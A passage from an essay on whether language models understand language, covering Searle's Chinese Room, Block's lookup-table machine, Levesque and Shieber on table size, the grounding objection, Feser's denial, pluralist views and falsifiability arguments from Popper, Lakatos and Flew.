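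Searle conceded a little more to a combined version, in which the robot's computer simulates every synapse of a human brain and the robot behaves exactly as a person would. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit such a robot with intentionality if we knew nothing else about it, but he thought we would stop doing so once we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. This sounds like Vannacci's rule that a system whose mechanism fully explains its behaviour has shown no understanding. But Searle thinks brains are machines, and that science could discover how they produce understanding without showing that people lack it. He objects to what the explanation of the robot contains, so the second form of the charge doesn't fit him.

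Searle's position is weaker when he turns to brains. He says that understanding depends on their "causal powers", as photosynthesis depends on a certain chemistry, but he doesn't say which powers these are. Biologists can explain what chlorophyll does, whereas Searle can say only that people understand things and that their brains are somehow responsible, not what neurons do that chips could not. His argument against programs relies on the man in the room, so it doesn't require him to identify these powers. He does need to identify them to support his further claim that today's computers lack them.

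### Block's conversation machine

Searle thought the question of how we know that other people understand was beside the point. The philosopher Ned Block challenged the connection between behaviour and intelligence more directly. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he argued against defining intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He had already improved this definition on his opponents' behalf. Because it refers to a capacity, it isn't refuted by flukes, or by intelligent people who are paralysed or prefer to act stupid. Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

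Block then described a machine that has the capacity but, he argued, no intelligence. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because there are finitely many words and keystrokes. A huge team of programmers goes through all of these conversations and keeps those in which the second party's replies make sense, perhaps choosing the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the conversations they keep. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge types again, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. It continues like this for the hour.

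This extends LOOK-UP, the table of falling times, to conversation. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever thing it prints. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but anyone who learned how he produced them would stop treating them as evidence of his skill.

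Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. His conclusion is narrower than Searle's, because he rules out only one kind of process, a trivial search through an enormous memory, and allows that many others could be intelligent. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians who talked and traded with us unintelligent because psychologists found that their minds worked quite differently from ours. In a note he also disagrees with Searle about systems in which a little person shuffles symbols. He says some of them would be intelligent, depending on whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among ours.

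*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* disputes that the example shows even this much. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence. A difference in behaviour might appear if the judge asks about something that happened this morning, since a machine whose programmers finished last year has no informed reply. Block answered a similar worry by saying that the machine could imitate an intelligent person who had been out of touch for years, like Robinson Crusoe.

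### How large the table would have to be

Block considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He cited George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, assumed arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and supposed that an hour's conversation might use a hundred such sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings. He replied that a definition has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, including physically impossible machines. If someone defines a triangle as a figure that people find pointy, we can refute the definition with a figure too small for anyone to draw. Block added that his machine might be physically possible anyway. If matter is infinitely divisible, for example, there may be no limit to how much information a small space can hold.

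The computer scientist Hector Levesque thought the size of such a table mattered a good deal. His 2009 paper *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* replaces the Chinese Room with a Summation Room, where a man who can't add uses a book to find the sum of twenty ten-digit numbers. He turns to the chapter numbered by the first number on his list, then to the section numbered by the second, and so on through twenty levels until he reaches the printed total. Since there are 10¹⁰ possibilities for each number, the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. More usual estimates are nearer 10⁸⁰ atoms, which would raise that to about 10¹²⁰ entries per atom.

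A pamphlet could do the same job. It would contain a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits, and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque says that a man who memorised it would be adding, not merely simulating addition. Levesque also imagines a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, some 10²⁰ entries, which he thinks is about the limit of what anyone could build. A man who used it to keep a running total would still be adding, only in larger chunks than we do. Both methods count as adding because the man takes the problem apart, solves the pieces and combines the results, in a way that would also work on a longer list.

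Levesque is responding to Searle's answer to the systems reply, which is that he could memorise the book for Chinese and still not know Chinese. Levesque argues that this depends on the book, and that being able to imagine a book that gives perfect answers without teaching the language is no reason to trust that one could exist. No book could do this even for modest addition problems without teaching addition, and conversation is harder than addition.

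The comparison helps most with the worry that a system could fake understanding by using stored answers. It is less clear that it helps with meaning, because Levesque grants that the man with the pamphlet may never have heard of addition, and that the pamphlet could use symbols he doesn't even recognise as digits. Levesque says the man would still know how to add. On an ability-based account that is right, and the man in the Chinese Room might likewise know Chinese without realising it. But Searle would say that both men lack understanding in the same way, since the man with the pamphlet produces correct totals with no idea that they are about numbers.

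Another computer scientist, Stuart Shieber (2014), calculated in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* how long a real lookup table could sustain a conversation. He assumed that people speak about 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, where a bit is one choice between two possibilities. That comes to 16.7 bits a second, so every extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by 2^16.7, or roughly 100,000. He then assumed that the table stores one bit in every cube whose sides are a Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which is far more storage than any engineer could hope for. A table that filled the universe at this density would run out after 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times as wide, the table would last about half a second longer. A large table is also slow to consult, because no signal travels faster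 than light, and allowing for this cuts the limit to 27 seconds.

These figures don't answer Block's point about definitions, which Shieber had already accepted. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) agreed that an unintelligent machine with perfect conversation is conceivable, so passing a conversational test cannot logically guarantee intelligence. He asked how strong the evidence could be in a universe like ours. Suppose an examiner picks 1,000 questions at random from all possible questions, and a machine gets three quarters of them right. He calculated that a machine able to answer fewer than half of all possible questions would have at most about one chance in 10²⁷ of scoring that high. Human examiners don't pick questions at random, and a machine might be good only at the sort of thing people tend to ask. Still, if the questions are varied enough, a long test can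 show both that the machine has a general capacity and that it hasn't stored all its replies.

Shieber said that this answers Block's argument but leaves room for others. Block himself suggested a program that combines a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It might do as well as a bored or distracted person, though a patient examiner could probably expose it. His example of a computer that predicts what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body is harder to dismiss. It needs no exponentially growing table, since it solves the same equations over and over, and it could presumably run for years. Block suggested that when it produced your philosophical remarks, it would be calculating trajectories rather than doing philosophy. He also doubted that a robot would be thinking if its computer worked out your replies from a theory of your psychology.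 Shieber found this second claim hard to distinguish from Searle's position, and reported that Block later thought it went too far.

A language model that handles new conversations must use a more compact method than storing every possible conversation in a table. But we can't learn what that method is from the size of the table, so counting the table's entries can't settle whether the model understands. Someone who thinks the method doesn't amount to understanding needs an objection to the method itself.

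### Words learned only from words

The man in the Chinese Room could learn what Chinese words mean by going outside and seeing what people point to when they speak. This suggests a *grounding objection*, that words learned only from other words lack contact with what they refer to. The psychologist Stevan Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more entries and never to the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller raised the same objection to language models by imagining an octopus that learns to imitate telegraph messages without having seen anything they describe.

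Levesque's discussion shows why dictionaries normally work. A man could learn Chinese from a thick English manual because he already knows what "dog" means and only has to connect a new symbol to that meaning. Levesque says the challenge for AI is closer to writing a manual for learning Chinese as a first language. The grounding objection is that text alone could never be such a manual.

Searle's argument would apply to a robot with cameras as much as to a chatbot, whereas a defender of the grounding objection can accept that the right senses and actions would solve the problem. The grounding objection is a version of the causal-history requirement, so sceptics who accept it can change their minds about a system that learned from images and from handling things. They should say beforehand how much contact with the world would be enough, since developers already train many models on pictures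 as well as text. If they always ask for more, the first form of the charge applies again.

The main reply is that meaning may lie partly in *inferential role*, the pattern of conclusions people can draw from a word and reasons they have for using it. Someone who understands "uncle" knows that an uncle is a relative, that he has a niece or nephew, and that an only child with no spouse can't be one. For "prime number", it is hard to think of anything else to know, because nobody has ever seen or touched a prime number. A system could learn much of this pattern from text alone.

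Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defended a theory of this type, in which a word's meaning has two parts, its role in thinking and its relation to things in the world. On such a theory, a system trained only on text could have much of the first part and a weak or borrowed version of the second, because its words came from people who had encountered the things they wrote about. This leaves room for partial understanding, which Searle rules out. He says that a computer's understanding is "zero", whereas his own understanding of German is only incomplete.

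But inferential role can't fully determine the meaning of every word. A complete list of how "left" and "right" relate to each other and to "turn", "hand" and "opposite" would still hold if we swapped the two words throughout, so it doesn't determine which side is which. Adding that most people write with their right hand and have their heart towards the left would settle this only for someone who can already find a hand or a heart. The grounding objection is stronger the more a word's meaning depends on recognising or handling something, and it has little force for logic or arithmetic. A person might reasonably say that a text-only model understands "prime number" but not that it fully understands "left".

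Searle wouldn't accept inferential role as an answer to the Chinese Room, because the man's rules could contain all the relations between the symbols and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The systems reply applies to this objection too. If meaning depends partly on inferential role, we should look for it in the whole pattern of rules and symbols, and we shouldn't expect to find it by asking the man.

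### Feser on simulation and stage magic

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) defends the principled denial in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, his reply to Chen and colleagues' article in *Nature*. He begins with their definition of general intelligence, which relies on the idea of a cognitive task. He argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" means "of the kind that requires intelligence", and that it is too broad because a good enough imitation would satisfy it. A miner who defines gold as a yellowish metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold and not pyrite, even if he has found gold.

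The charge of circularity is easier to answer. Chen and colleagues could list the tasks, such as proving theorems and summarising reports, without using the word "cognitive", though they would still have to defend the list separately. The charge that the definition is too broad is more serious. Block's machine supports it, because the machine could satisfy a purely behavioural definition of conversational intelligence. Chen and colleagues might reply that they are describing evidence that is good enough in practice, and the counting argument would support that reply. But they would then not have said what intelligence is, which Feser wants to know before he considers who has it.

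His own answer is that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. Abilities in mathematics or science result from intelligence but don't constitute it, just as water's clarity and its being liquid at room temperature result from its chemical composition. This account describes what understanding would involve without mentioning what machines are bad at. But it doesn't by itself exclude machines, because someone who thinks that models reason and form concepts could accept all of it.

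So Feser needs a further premise, that computers can only simulate these things. He compares them to stage magicians. Even if nobody could tell Penn and Teller's tricks from real magic, we would still know that they weren't doing magic, because they use sleight of hand and other ordinary methods. Improving the tricks would only improve the illusion. Similarly, Feser says, AI algorithms respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. More data may stop a program from making revealing mistakes, but this only makes the simulation more convincing. He considers this a conceptual point about how the programs work, not one of several competing hypotheses to explain how well they perform. Whether such a point must also be falsifiable is a separate question.

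The comparison with magic illustrates the premise but doesn't support it. We can tell that a conjuror's methods don't produce real magic because we know real magic would require some power beyond the ordinary workings of nature. To conclude in the same way that computers don't understand, we would already have to know that understanding requires something their methods can't supply, which is the point in dispute. Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet has the same limitation. A simulated storm isn't a storm, but a man who follows Levesque's pamphlet really adds, so we would need to know whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition.

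Feser also says that mimicry is all that computer architectures "are designed to do". Even if every designer intended only mimicry, that wouldn't settle whether the systems understand, because a copy can sometimes do what the original does, as a copied key opens the same door.

Feser gives a better reason in an earlier post, which Mind Matters (2019) quotes. He writes that the current in a computer has no more meaning than the current in a toaster, apart from what its designers intend, and that all the intelligence lies in the designers and users. Searle made the same claim when he said that the people outside the room supply whatever information the symbols carry. The claim is persuasive for a machine whose builders decide what each state stands for, such as a pocket calculator. But nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in a language model's middle layers. Training shapes them, and researchers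 have to find out what they respond to. Feser could answer that the text still gets its meaning from human writers and readers. But he would need to show that nothing in training could give the model's own states any meaning, and the comparisons with a toaster and a conjuror don't show that.

Neurons also respond to physical properties, in the form of chemical and electrical signals. If a process that responds only to physical properties can't involve understanding, then brains don't understand by virtue of what their neurons do. A reader raised this point under Feser's post by pasting in a reply from Anthropic's model Claude, and another reader answered that it was no embarrassment. In the tradition Feser follows, which goes back to Aristotle and Aquinas, this is why people must have an immaterial intellect. Feser argues for that view at length in his book *Immortal Souls*, though in the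 post he mostly takes his premise for granted. His case against machines therefore depends on a disputed theory of human beings. Searle can't accept that theory, because he thinks understanding is something brains do.

One remark in the post is also in tension with the rest of it. Feser says that people can often trip programs up, and that the mistakes reveal that the programs don't understand what they are "saying". If he means this as evidence, then a program that people can no longer trip up must provide at least some evidence that it does understand, because a failure can't lower the odds of understanding unless a success would raise them. He could drop the remark without weakening his main argument, but if he keeps it, he can't also say that a flawless performance would be no evidence of understanding.

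## The case that the question has no single answer

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agreed on every fact about LOOK-UP and EQUATION but still disagreed about which system understood falling objects better. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that much of the dispute about language models is like this. In their view, believers and sceptics are both wrong to demand a single yes or no, because "understand" covers several things that nearly always occur together in people, while a machine can have some without the others. The position owes a good deal to two philosophers who died before chatbots were common and denied that understanding is something hidden behind what a person does.

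### Ryle and Wittgenstein

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that understanding is a kind of know-how. He rejected the idea that an intelligent act has two parts, a visible performance and a private act of thinking that guides it. He replied that thinking is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent thought to guide it, that thought would need another before it, and nobody could begin. Ryle said that people who look for a mind behind intelligent behaviour make a category mistake, like a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

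Ryle did not think one good performance was enough to show skill, since a soldier who hits the bull's-eye may have been lucky. To find out, we watch whether he can hit it again when the wind picks up or the target moves.

Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point in sections 143 to 155 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In one example, a man writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another watches, and the second man suddenly says that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula *n*² + *n* − 1, which gives 41 next, or noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just felt that the series was easy and continued it. Wittgenstein denied that any of these events is the understanding. The formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it, and someone else could continue the series without a formula. He advised readers to stop thinking of understanding as a mental process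 and to look at the circumstances in which people say "now I can go on", such as having learnt algebra and used similar formulas before. He also thought that there was no exact number of correct answers at which a pupil has mastered a series.

A teacher can still say plainly that a pupil understands. With a language model, only some of the usual circumstances for saying so are present. The model continues the series and explains the formula, but it wasn't taught through lessons as the pupil was, and it may fail on a variation that any pupil at that level would get right. People learnt to use the word "understands" about other people, and their habits don't settle whether to use it about a language model.

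An emphasis on use can also lead to a plain yes. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, discusses critics who asked ChatGPT to draw a grammatical tree for "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" and, when it failed, concluded that it lacked basic principles of linguistic structure. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't draw such a tree either but is a highly competent speaker. "What counts is use!" he writes. The view that the question has no single answer requires the further premise that using language involves different abilities, and that a machine can have some without the others.

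### Different modes of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) make a proposal of this kind in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They think human understanding relies on concepts, which are compact mental models of cause and effect that people can form from little data. Their example of progress in this kind of understanding is astronomy's move from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's law of gravity. Language models, by contrast, store statistical correlations on a scale nobody can picture.

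Such correlations can make a test misleading. BERT, an early language model from Google, was nearly as good as people at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers found that words such as "not" often indicated the right answer. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT did no better than guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer nevertheless ask whether "shortcut" would still be the right word if a system's correlations became good enough to do everything that human concepts do. They suggest that AI may already have produced new modes of understanding, suited to different problems as species are suited to different environments.

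Mitchell and Krakauer's astronomical example doesn't quite support the idea that there are two modes of understanding. Ptolemy's system and Newton's theory can both predict where Mars will appear next month, but Newton's can also predict what Mars would do if the Sun were twice as heavy. That looks like a difference of degree, whereas two modes should each succeed where the other fails. AlphaFold, which they also mention, is a better example. It predicts the shapes of proteins that no biochemist could work out unaided, while a biochemist can explain why a particular chain folds as it does.

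In 2022, they expected machines to do best where there is a great deal of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where there is little knowledge but clear causes. By 2026, Millière and Buckner reported in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that models were increasingly good at advanced competition mathematics, which requires valid proofs and not just stored facts. Pluralists therefore need to describe each mode by how it works. If they reserved the human mode for whatever machines still did badly, the first form of the charge would apply to them too.

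### What researchers said when someone asked them

Mitchell and Krakauer illustrated the disagreement with a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, who develop software for handling language. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense".

The organisers' report, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), explains that they deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. The even split may therefore reflect disagreement about machines, about the word, or about both. Agreement was 61% in the United States and only 31% in Europe. Researchers in both places could study the same systems, so some of the gap probably came from how they used the word. Overall agreement rose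 to 67% for a model that also had images or other data, so contact with something beyond text mattered to a fair number of respondents. Many said they would have preferred a definition, but only 3 to 5% called any of the questions about understanding ill-posed.

In a newer survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked 303 researchers in several fields about existing systems between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% ticked language understanding as something current models lacked, although 29% agreed that the models were intelligent. Højer and colleagues see a change since 2022, but the comparison is shaky because the earlier question was about what a model could do in principle. An unticked box is also weak evidence of what someone believes, since 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment, meaning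 being situated in a physical environment, as something that systems like ChatGPT lacked.

### Understanding as a useful description

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models* (2023) that we attribute mental states to one another because doing so is useful. If we see a woman running towards a bus stop, we assume that she wants to catch the bus, and we can predict that she will wave to the driver. We don't need to know anything about her neurons. They think that Searle never explains in his Chinese Room argument what "real" understanding is. If a Chinese speaker replaced the man in the room, the people outside would notice no difference.

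Van Dijk and colleagues ask when it helps to treat a model as though it understood. A user who says "it has mixed up the two Smiths" knows what to correct in the next message. Engineers landing a rover on Mars, however, do better with physics than with guesses about what the rover wants. Scientists who study language models may also have reason to avoid mental terms, for instance because the terms fit badly with what neuroscientists have found about mental states in brains. On this view, a user can reasonably say that a model understands her question, while a scientist can reasonably decline to say so. Van Dijk and colleagues add that they are not telling anyone to treat models as though they understand.

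They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. You could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and to ask what move would then make sense. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts something's behaviour reliably and in detail, it really does have beliefs, because having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way. He thought the predictions worked because they picked out real patterns in behaviour that someone who looked only at the physics would miss.

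Van Dijk and colleagues say that whether we attribute understanding depends on how valuable doing so is to us, not on whether mental states are actual properties of the system. They count more kinds of value than Dennett does, including the consolation someone might get from a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. This makes their view weaker than his as an account of understanding. Suppose a widower feels better when he believes the chatbot understands his grief. His comfort is a benefit, but it is no reason to expect the chatbot to reply sensibly when he tells it something new about his wife. If only predictive success counts, a reply that makes no sense can show him that he was wrong.

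### Uneven abilities

We can predict people partly because their abilities come in familiar combinations. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can normally count the letters in a short word. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that we should not expect the same combinations in AI. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no principled way to decide how much each should count. So they deny that all intelligent things can be ranked on one scale, even roughly.

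Without that scale, we can't infer, as critics of AI often do, that a system is far below us because it made a mistake no human would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that such a mistake shows only a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and our optical illusions might look ridiculous to a creature that didn't have them. Some odd mistakes also have a good explanation. Image classifiers mislabeled pictures that researchers had altered in ways people couldn't see, but later experiments found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that really were in the pictures. The same reasoning counts against enthusiasts, because a high IQ score may go with other abilities in people but may show only skill at IQ tests in a machine.

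This argument is about intelligence in general, and it applies only in part to understanding. Understanding is of a particular subject, so a failure on that subject matters more than a failure elsewhere. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still get variations of the question of which is heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers, wrong. Such a mistake is very little evidence about whether the model understands algebra, but it is some evidence that the model doesn't understand weight. That evidence would be strong if the model kept making mistakes whenever someone reworded the question. Believers can't attribute every failure to strangeness, because then no result could count against them.

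### Making one claim precise

Chen, Grimm and colleagues offer a five-step guide for turning a vague claim about understanding into one that people can check. For example, a salesman might tell a law firm that is considering an AI system, "This model understands contract law."

1. *Specify the system.* Suppose the salesman means one trained model with access to a database of cases.
2. *Specify the target.* Contract law includes drafting, interpreting clauses and working out damages, and it differs between countries. Suppose the firm cares about whether an exchange of emails has created a binding contract in English law.
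3. *Say what kind of understanding is in question.* The firm mainly wants correct advice, so it chooses an ability-based account and asks for the ability to give the right answer when the facts change.
4. *Check that the evidence fits the claim, and narrow the claim if it doesn't.* The salesman points to a high score on the bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass before they can practise. That is evidence about a different legal system and a much wider range of subjects.
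5. *Give a verdict on the claim that is left.*

GPT-4's bar exam score, which Chen, Grimm and colleagues note was in the top tenth, also raises a subtler problem at the fourth step. Such a score is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because it usually goes with relevant knowledge and an ability to handle new cases. Nobody can assume the score goes with these in a model, for the reason Chilson and Schwitzgebel give about IQ tests.

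The firm could get better evidence from pairs of cases. Suppose a seller offers a van for £5,000 and the buyer replies, "I'll give you £4,500." In English law this counter-offer ends the original offer, so if the seller refuses, the buyer can't then form a contract by agreeing to £5,000. If the buyer had only asked whether he could pay in instalments, the offer would have stayed open and he could still have accepted it. A system that gets many such pairs right, with unfamiliar goods and wording, has the ability the firm asked about. If the firm had chosen a model-based account, it would also want evidence that something inside the system tracks whether the offer is still open, and that this affects the answer.

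The salesman's claim is now "With this database, the model can reliably tell whether an exchange of emails has created a contract in English law, including when small changes in the facts matter." This is less exciting than his original claim, but the firm can test it.

### Can everyone be right?

An obvious objection is that pluralism lets each side win by choosing its own definition. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, give an example that seems to invite this objection. They imagine Z, a chatbot that does better than people on every test anyone will ever devise but seems to have no experiences. They say a system *functionally* understands a task if it does the task at least as well as a human expert, and *consciously* understands the task if it is also conscious. If Z is not conscious, it understands only in the first sense, so the believer and the sceptic can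 both claim to be right.

But choosing a definition doesn't settle whether a system meets it. If the law firm's system gives the same answer to the counter-offer and the enquiry, it lacks the ability in question, even if the salesman prefers an ability-based account. Some definitions are also bad. Under Goldstein and Stanovsky's functional definition, nearly everyone who plays chess fails to understand it, because nearly everyone is worse than an expert. A pluralist can reject that definition and still accept several others. Chen, Grimm and colleagues suggest that the choice of definition should depend on what the system is for. Performance may matter most in a tool, whereas someone choosing an AI therapist might care more about its history with the patient, or about whether it feels anything.

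Pluralism makes it easier to cheat by changing what counts as understanding. A sceptic who asks for an ability can ask for experience instead once a model has the ability, and a believer who cites internal representations can switch to citing test scores when researchers fail to find the representations. The guide helps only if people complete the third step before they see the results.

Searle would have a deeper complaint, because he used "understanding" to refer to whatever he has with English and lacks with Chinese, not to offer one definition among several. He thought this was one thing, which a machine either has or doesn't have, and pluralists have to show that it is more than one. The word "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a stone can be jade in one sense but not the other. "Gold" names a single element, so pyrite isn't gold in any sense.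 If understanding is like jade, many believers and sceptics have been arguing about different things, but if it is like gold, one side is wrong.

Pluralists need actual cases of systems that cope well with new problems but lack the right internal model. Imagining such a system isn't enough, since we can also imagine something yellow and heavy that isn't gold. Chen, Grimm and colleagues leave open whether ability-based and model-based accounts might converge in practice. If every system that could handle enough new contract cases turned out to keep track of offers and acceptances internally, the same systems would understand contract law under both accounts, and there would be less reason to treat the ability and the internal model as separate kinds of understanding.

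## Whether the denial can be refuted, and whether it must be

Agüera y Arcas and Wright both complained that no observation could count against some denials of machine understanding. This is a serious objection to anyone who predicts that models will fail at something, because a prediction has to rule out some possible results. But many respectable claims aren't predictions. For example, nobody expects an experiment to refute the claim that there is no largest prime number. So whether sceptics are dodging the evidence depends on what kind of claim they are making.

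### What it takes to refute a theory

In Vienna in 1919, the young philosopher Karl Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would now presumably add this case to that experience.

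Popper (1957), in *Science*, imagined two men, one who drowns a child and one who dies trying to save a child. It bothered him that Adler's theory could explain both. By Adler's account, both men felt inferior, and the murderer needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, while the rescuer needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that light from distant stars bends as it passes the sun, so those stars should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If the photographs taken in 1919 had clearly shown no shift, they would have counted against the theory. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, and that a successful prediction supports it only if the prediction could have failed. He also noticed that admirers of a refuted theory can always rescue it by adding an assumption or reinterpreting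 the theory. Such a change is ad hoc if it has no other purpose and no new testable consequence.

A single failed prediction rarely settles whether a hypothesis is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions to get a prediction from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with the planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained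 Mercury's orbit.

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point to all our beliefs. Someone determined to believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street can keep believing it after looking and seeing none, by supposing that he is on the wrong street or hallucinating. Popper accepted much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he granted that although a single real exception logically refutes a universal law, one contrary result is never enough in practice to reject a theory.

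The same difficulty arises for a sceptic about AI. Suppose she reasons like this:

1. This model doesn't understand stories.
2. Anything that doesn't understand stories can only guess when someone asks what the characters believe.
3. The questions on this test are new to the model, and the scoring is sound.
4. So the model will do no better than guessing.

If the model gets nine out of ten questions right, at least one of the first three steps is false, but the score doesn't show which. She could give up step 1. She could also say that the questions had leaked into the training text, or that a system could get the answers from their wording without understanding anything. Neither reply is dishonest, since the astronomers who defended Newton also blamed a background assumption.

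Imre Lakatos suggested how to tell good defences of a theory from bad ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, he thought scientists act reasonably when they protect a "hard core" of central claims by adjusting the assumptions around it. In Lakatos (1970), *Science as Successful Prediction*, a series of theories is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrial society and, when it came in backward Russia, explained why afterwards.

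By this standard, Neptune was a success for Newton's theory and Vulcan was a respectable failure, because astronomers could look for Vulcan and did. If they had replied that no telescope could detect it, they would have protected the theory without risking refutation.

We can sort the sceptic's replies about stories in the same way. If the questions leaked, the model should score lower on newly written ones. If the wording gave the answers away, the score should drop once the clues are removed, as BERT's did. But if she says only that such questions never tested *real* understanding, she has predicted nothing. Lakatos called this sort of change a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation", because it removes the contradiction by changing what the words mean.

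### The invisible gardener

Antony Flew described how someone can make a series of such changes without noticing in his short 1950 paper *Theology and Falsification*. Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle where flowers and weeds are growing. One says that a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch but see nobody, so the believer suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds. Nobody screams, the wires never move and the dogs never bark. The believer still insists that there is a gardener, but one who has no scent, makes no sound and doesn't feel electric shocks. His companion finally asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

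Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". His example was people who say that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child is dying of cancer, they add that God's love is not merely human, or is inscrutable. Flew asked what would have to happen for them to admit that God does not love us.

In arguments about AI, the sceptic is often in the position of the man who believes in the gardener. Suppose a sceptic says that a model doesn't understand stories and will miss whatever the author leaves unsaid. When the model infers that the man with the burnt hamburger didn't eat it, the sceptic says that it understands only simple stories. When it follows a long novel, he says that it doesn't understand the characters as a reader would. When its remarks about them are as good as a reader's, he says that it lacks the real understanding behind such remarks. At that point he has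 to say how a model that lacks this understanding differs from one that has it.

Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a claim that rules nothing out has no content. That seems right, but a claim can rule something out even if nobody could ever check it. "A dinosaur sneezed on this spot exactly 80 million years ago" is false if no dinosaur did, though no evidence about it could have survived. Similarly, a critic can reply that the model has no conscious experience and that a model with real understanding would have some. This claim has content, but it isn't the one he started with, which was about what the model would miss in stories. He should acknowledge that he has given up that original claim.

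The philosopher R. M. Hare gave Flew a more radical answer. He said that religious statements aren't assertions and instead express what he called a *blik*, a general attitude to the world. Someone could likewise say that "machines don't understand" expresses a refusal to treat a machine as a partner in conversation. But a refusal isn't true or false, so on this reading anyone who says machines don't understand would not be contradicting people who think that models do.

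### Empirical, conceptual and mixed denials

An *empirical denial* is the claim that a model lacks something that observation could reveal, such as an ability to keep track of what each character in a story knows. The "stochastic parrot" hypothesis is empirical if it implies that models will fail at new problems and includes a definition of "new". A *conceptual denial* is the claim that, because of what understanding is, no system of that kind could understand, however well it performed. Searle's and Feser's denials are conceptual.

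A *mixed denial* combines a claim about what understanding requires with a factual claim that the model lacks it. The grounding objection is an example. Experiments with images or robots could provide evidence about whether a particular model has had contact with the things its words refer to, but only argument can settle whether meaning requires such contact. A defender can easily abuse a mixed denial by changing the requirement whenever an experiment counts against it, and by pointing to another of the model's failures whenever someone disputes the requirement.

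Someone who denies on empirical grounds that AI systems understand must name a result that would refute the denial. If the denial is conceptual, they don't have to, but they can't use it to predict that machines will fail.

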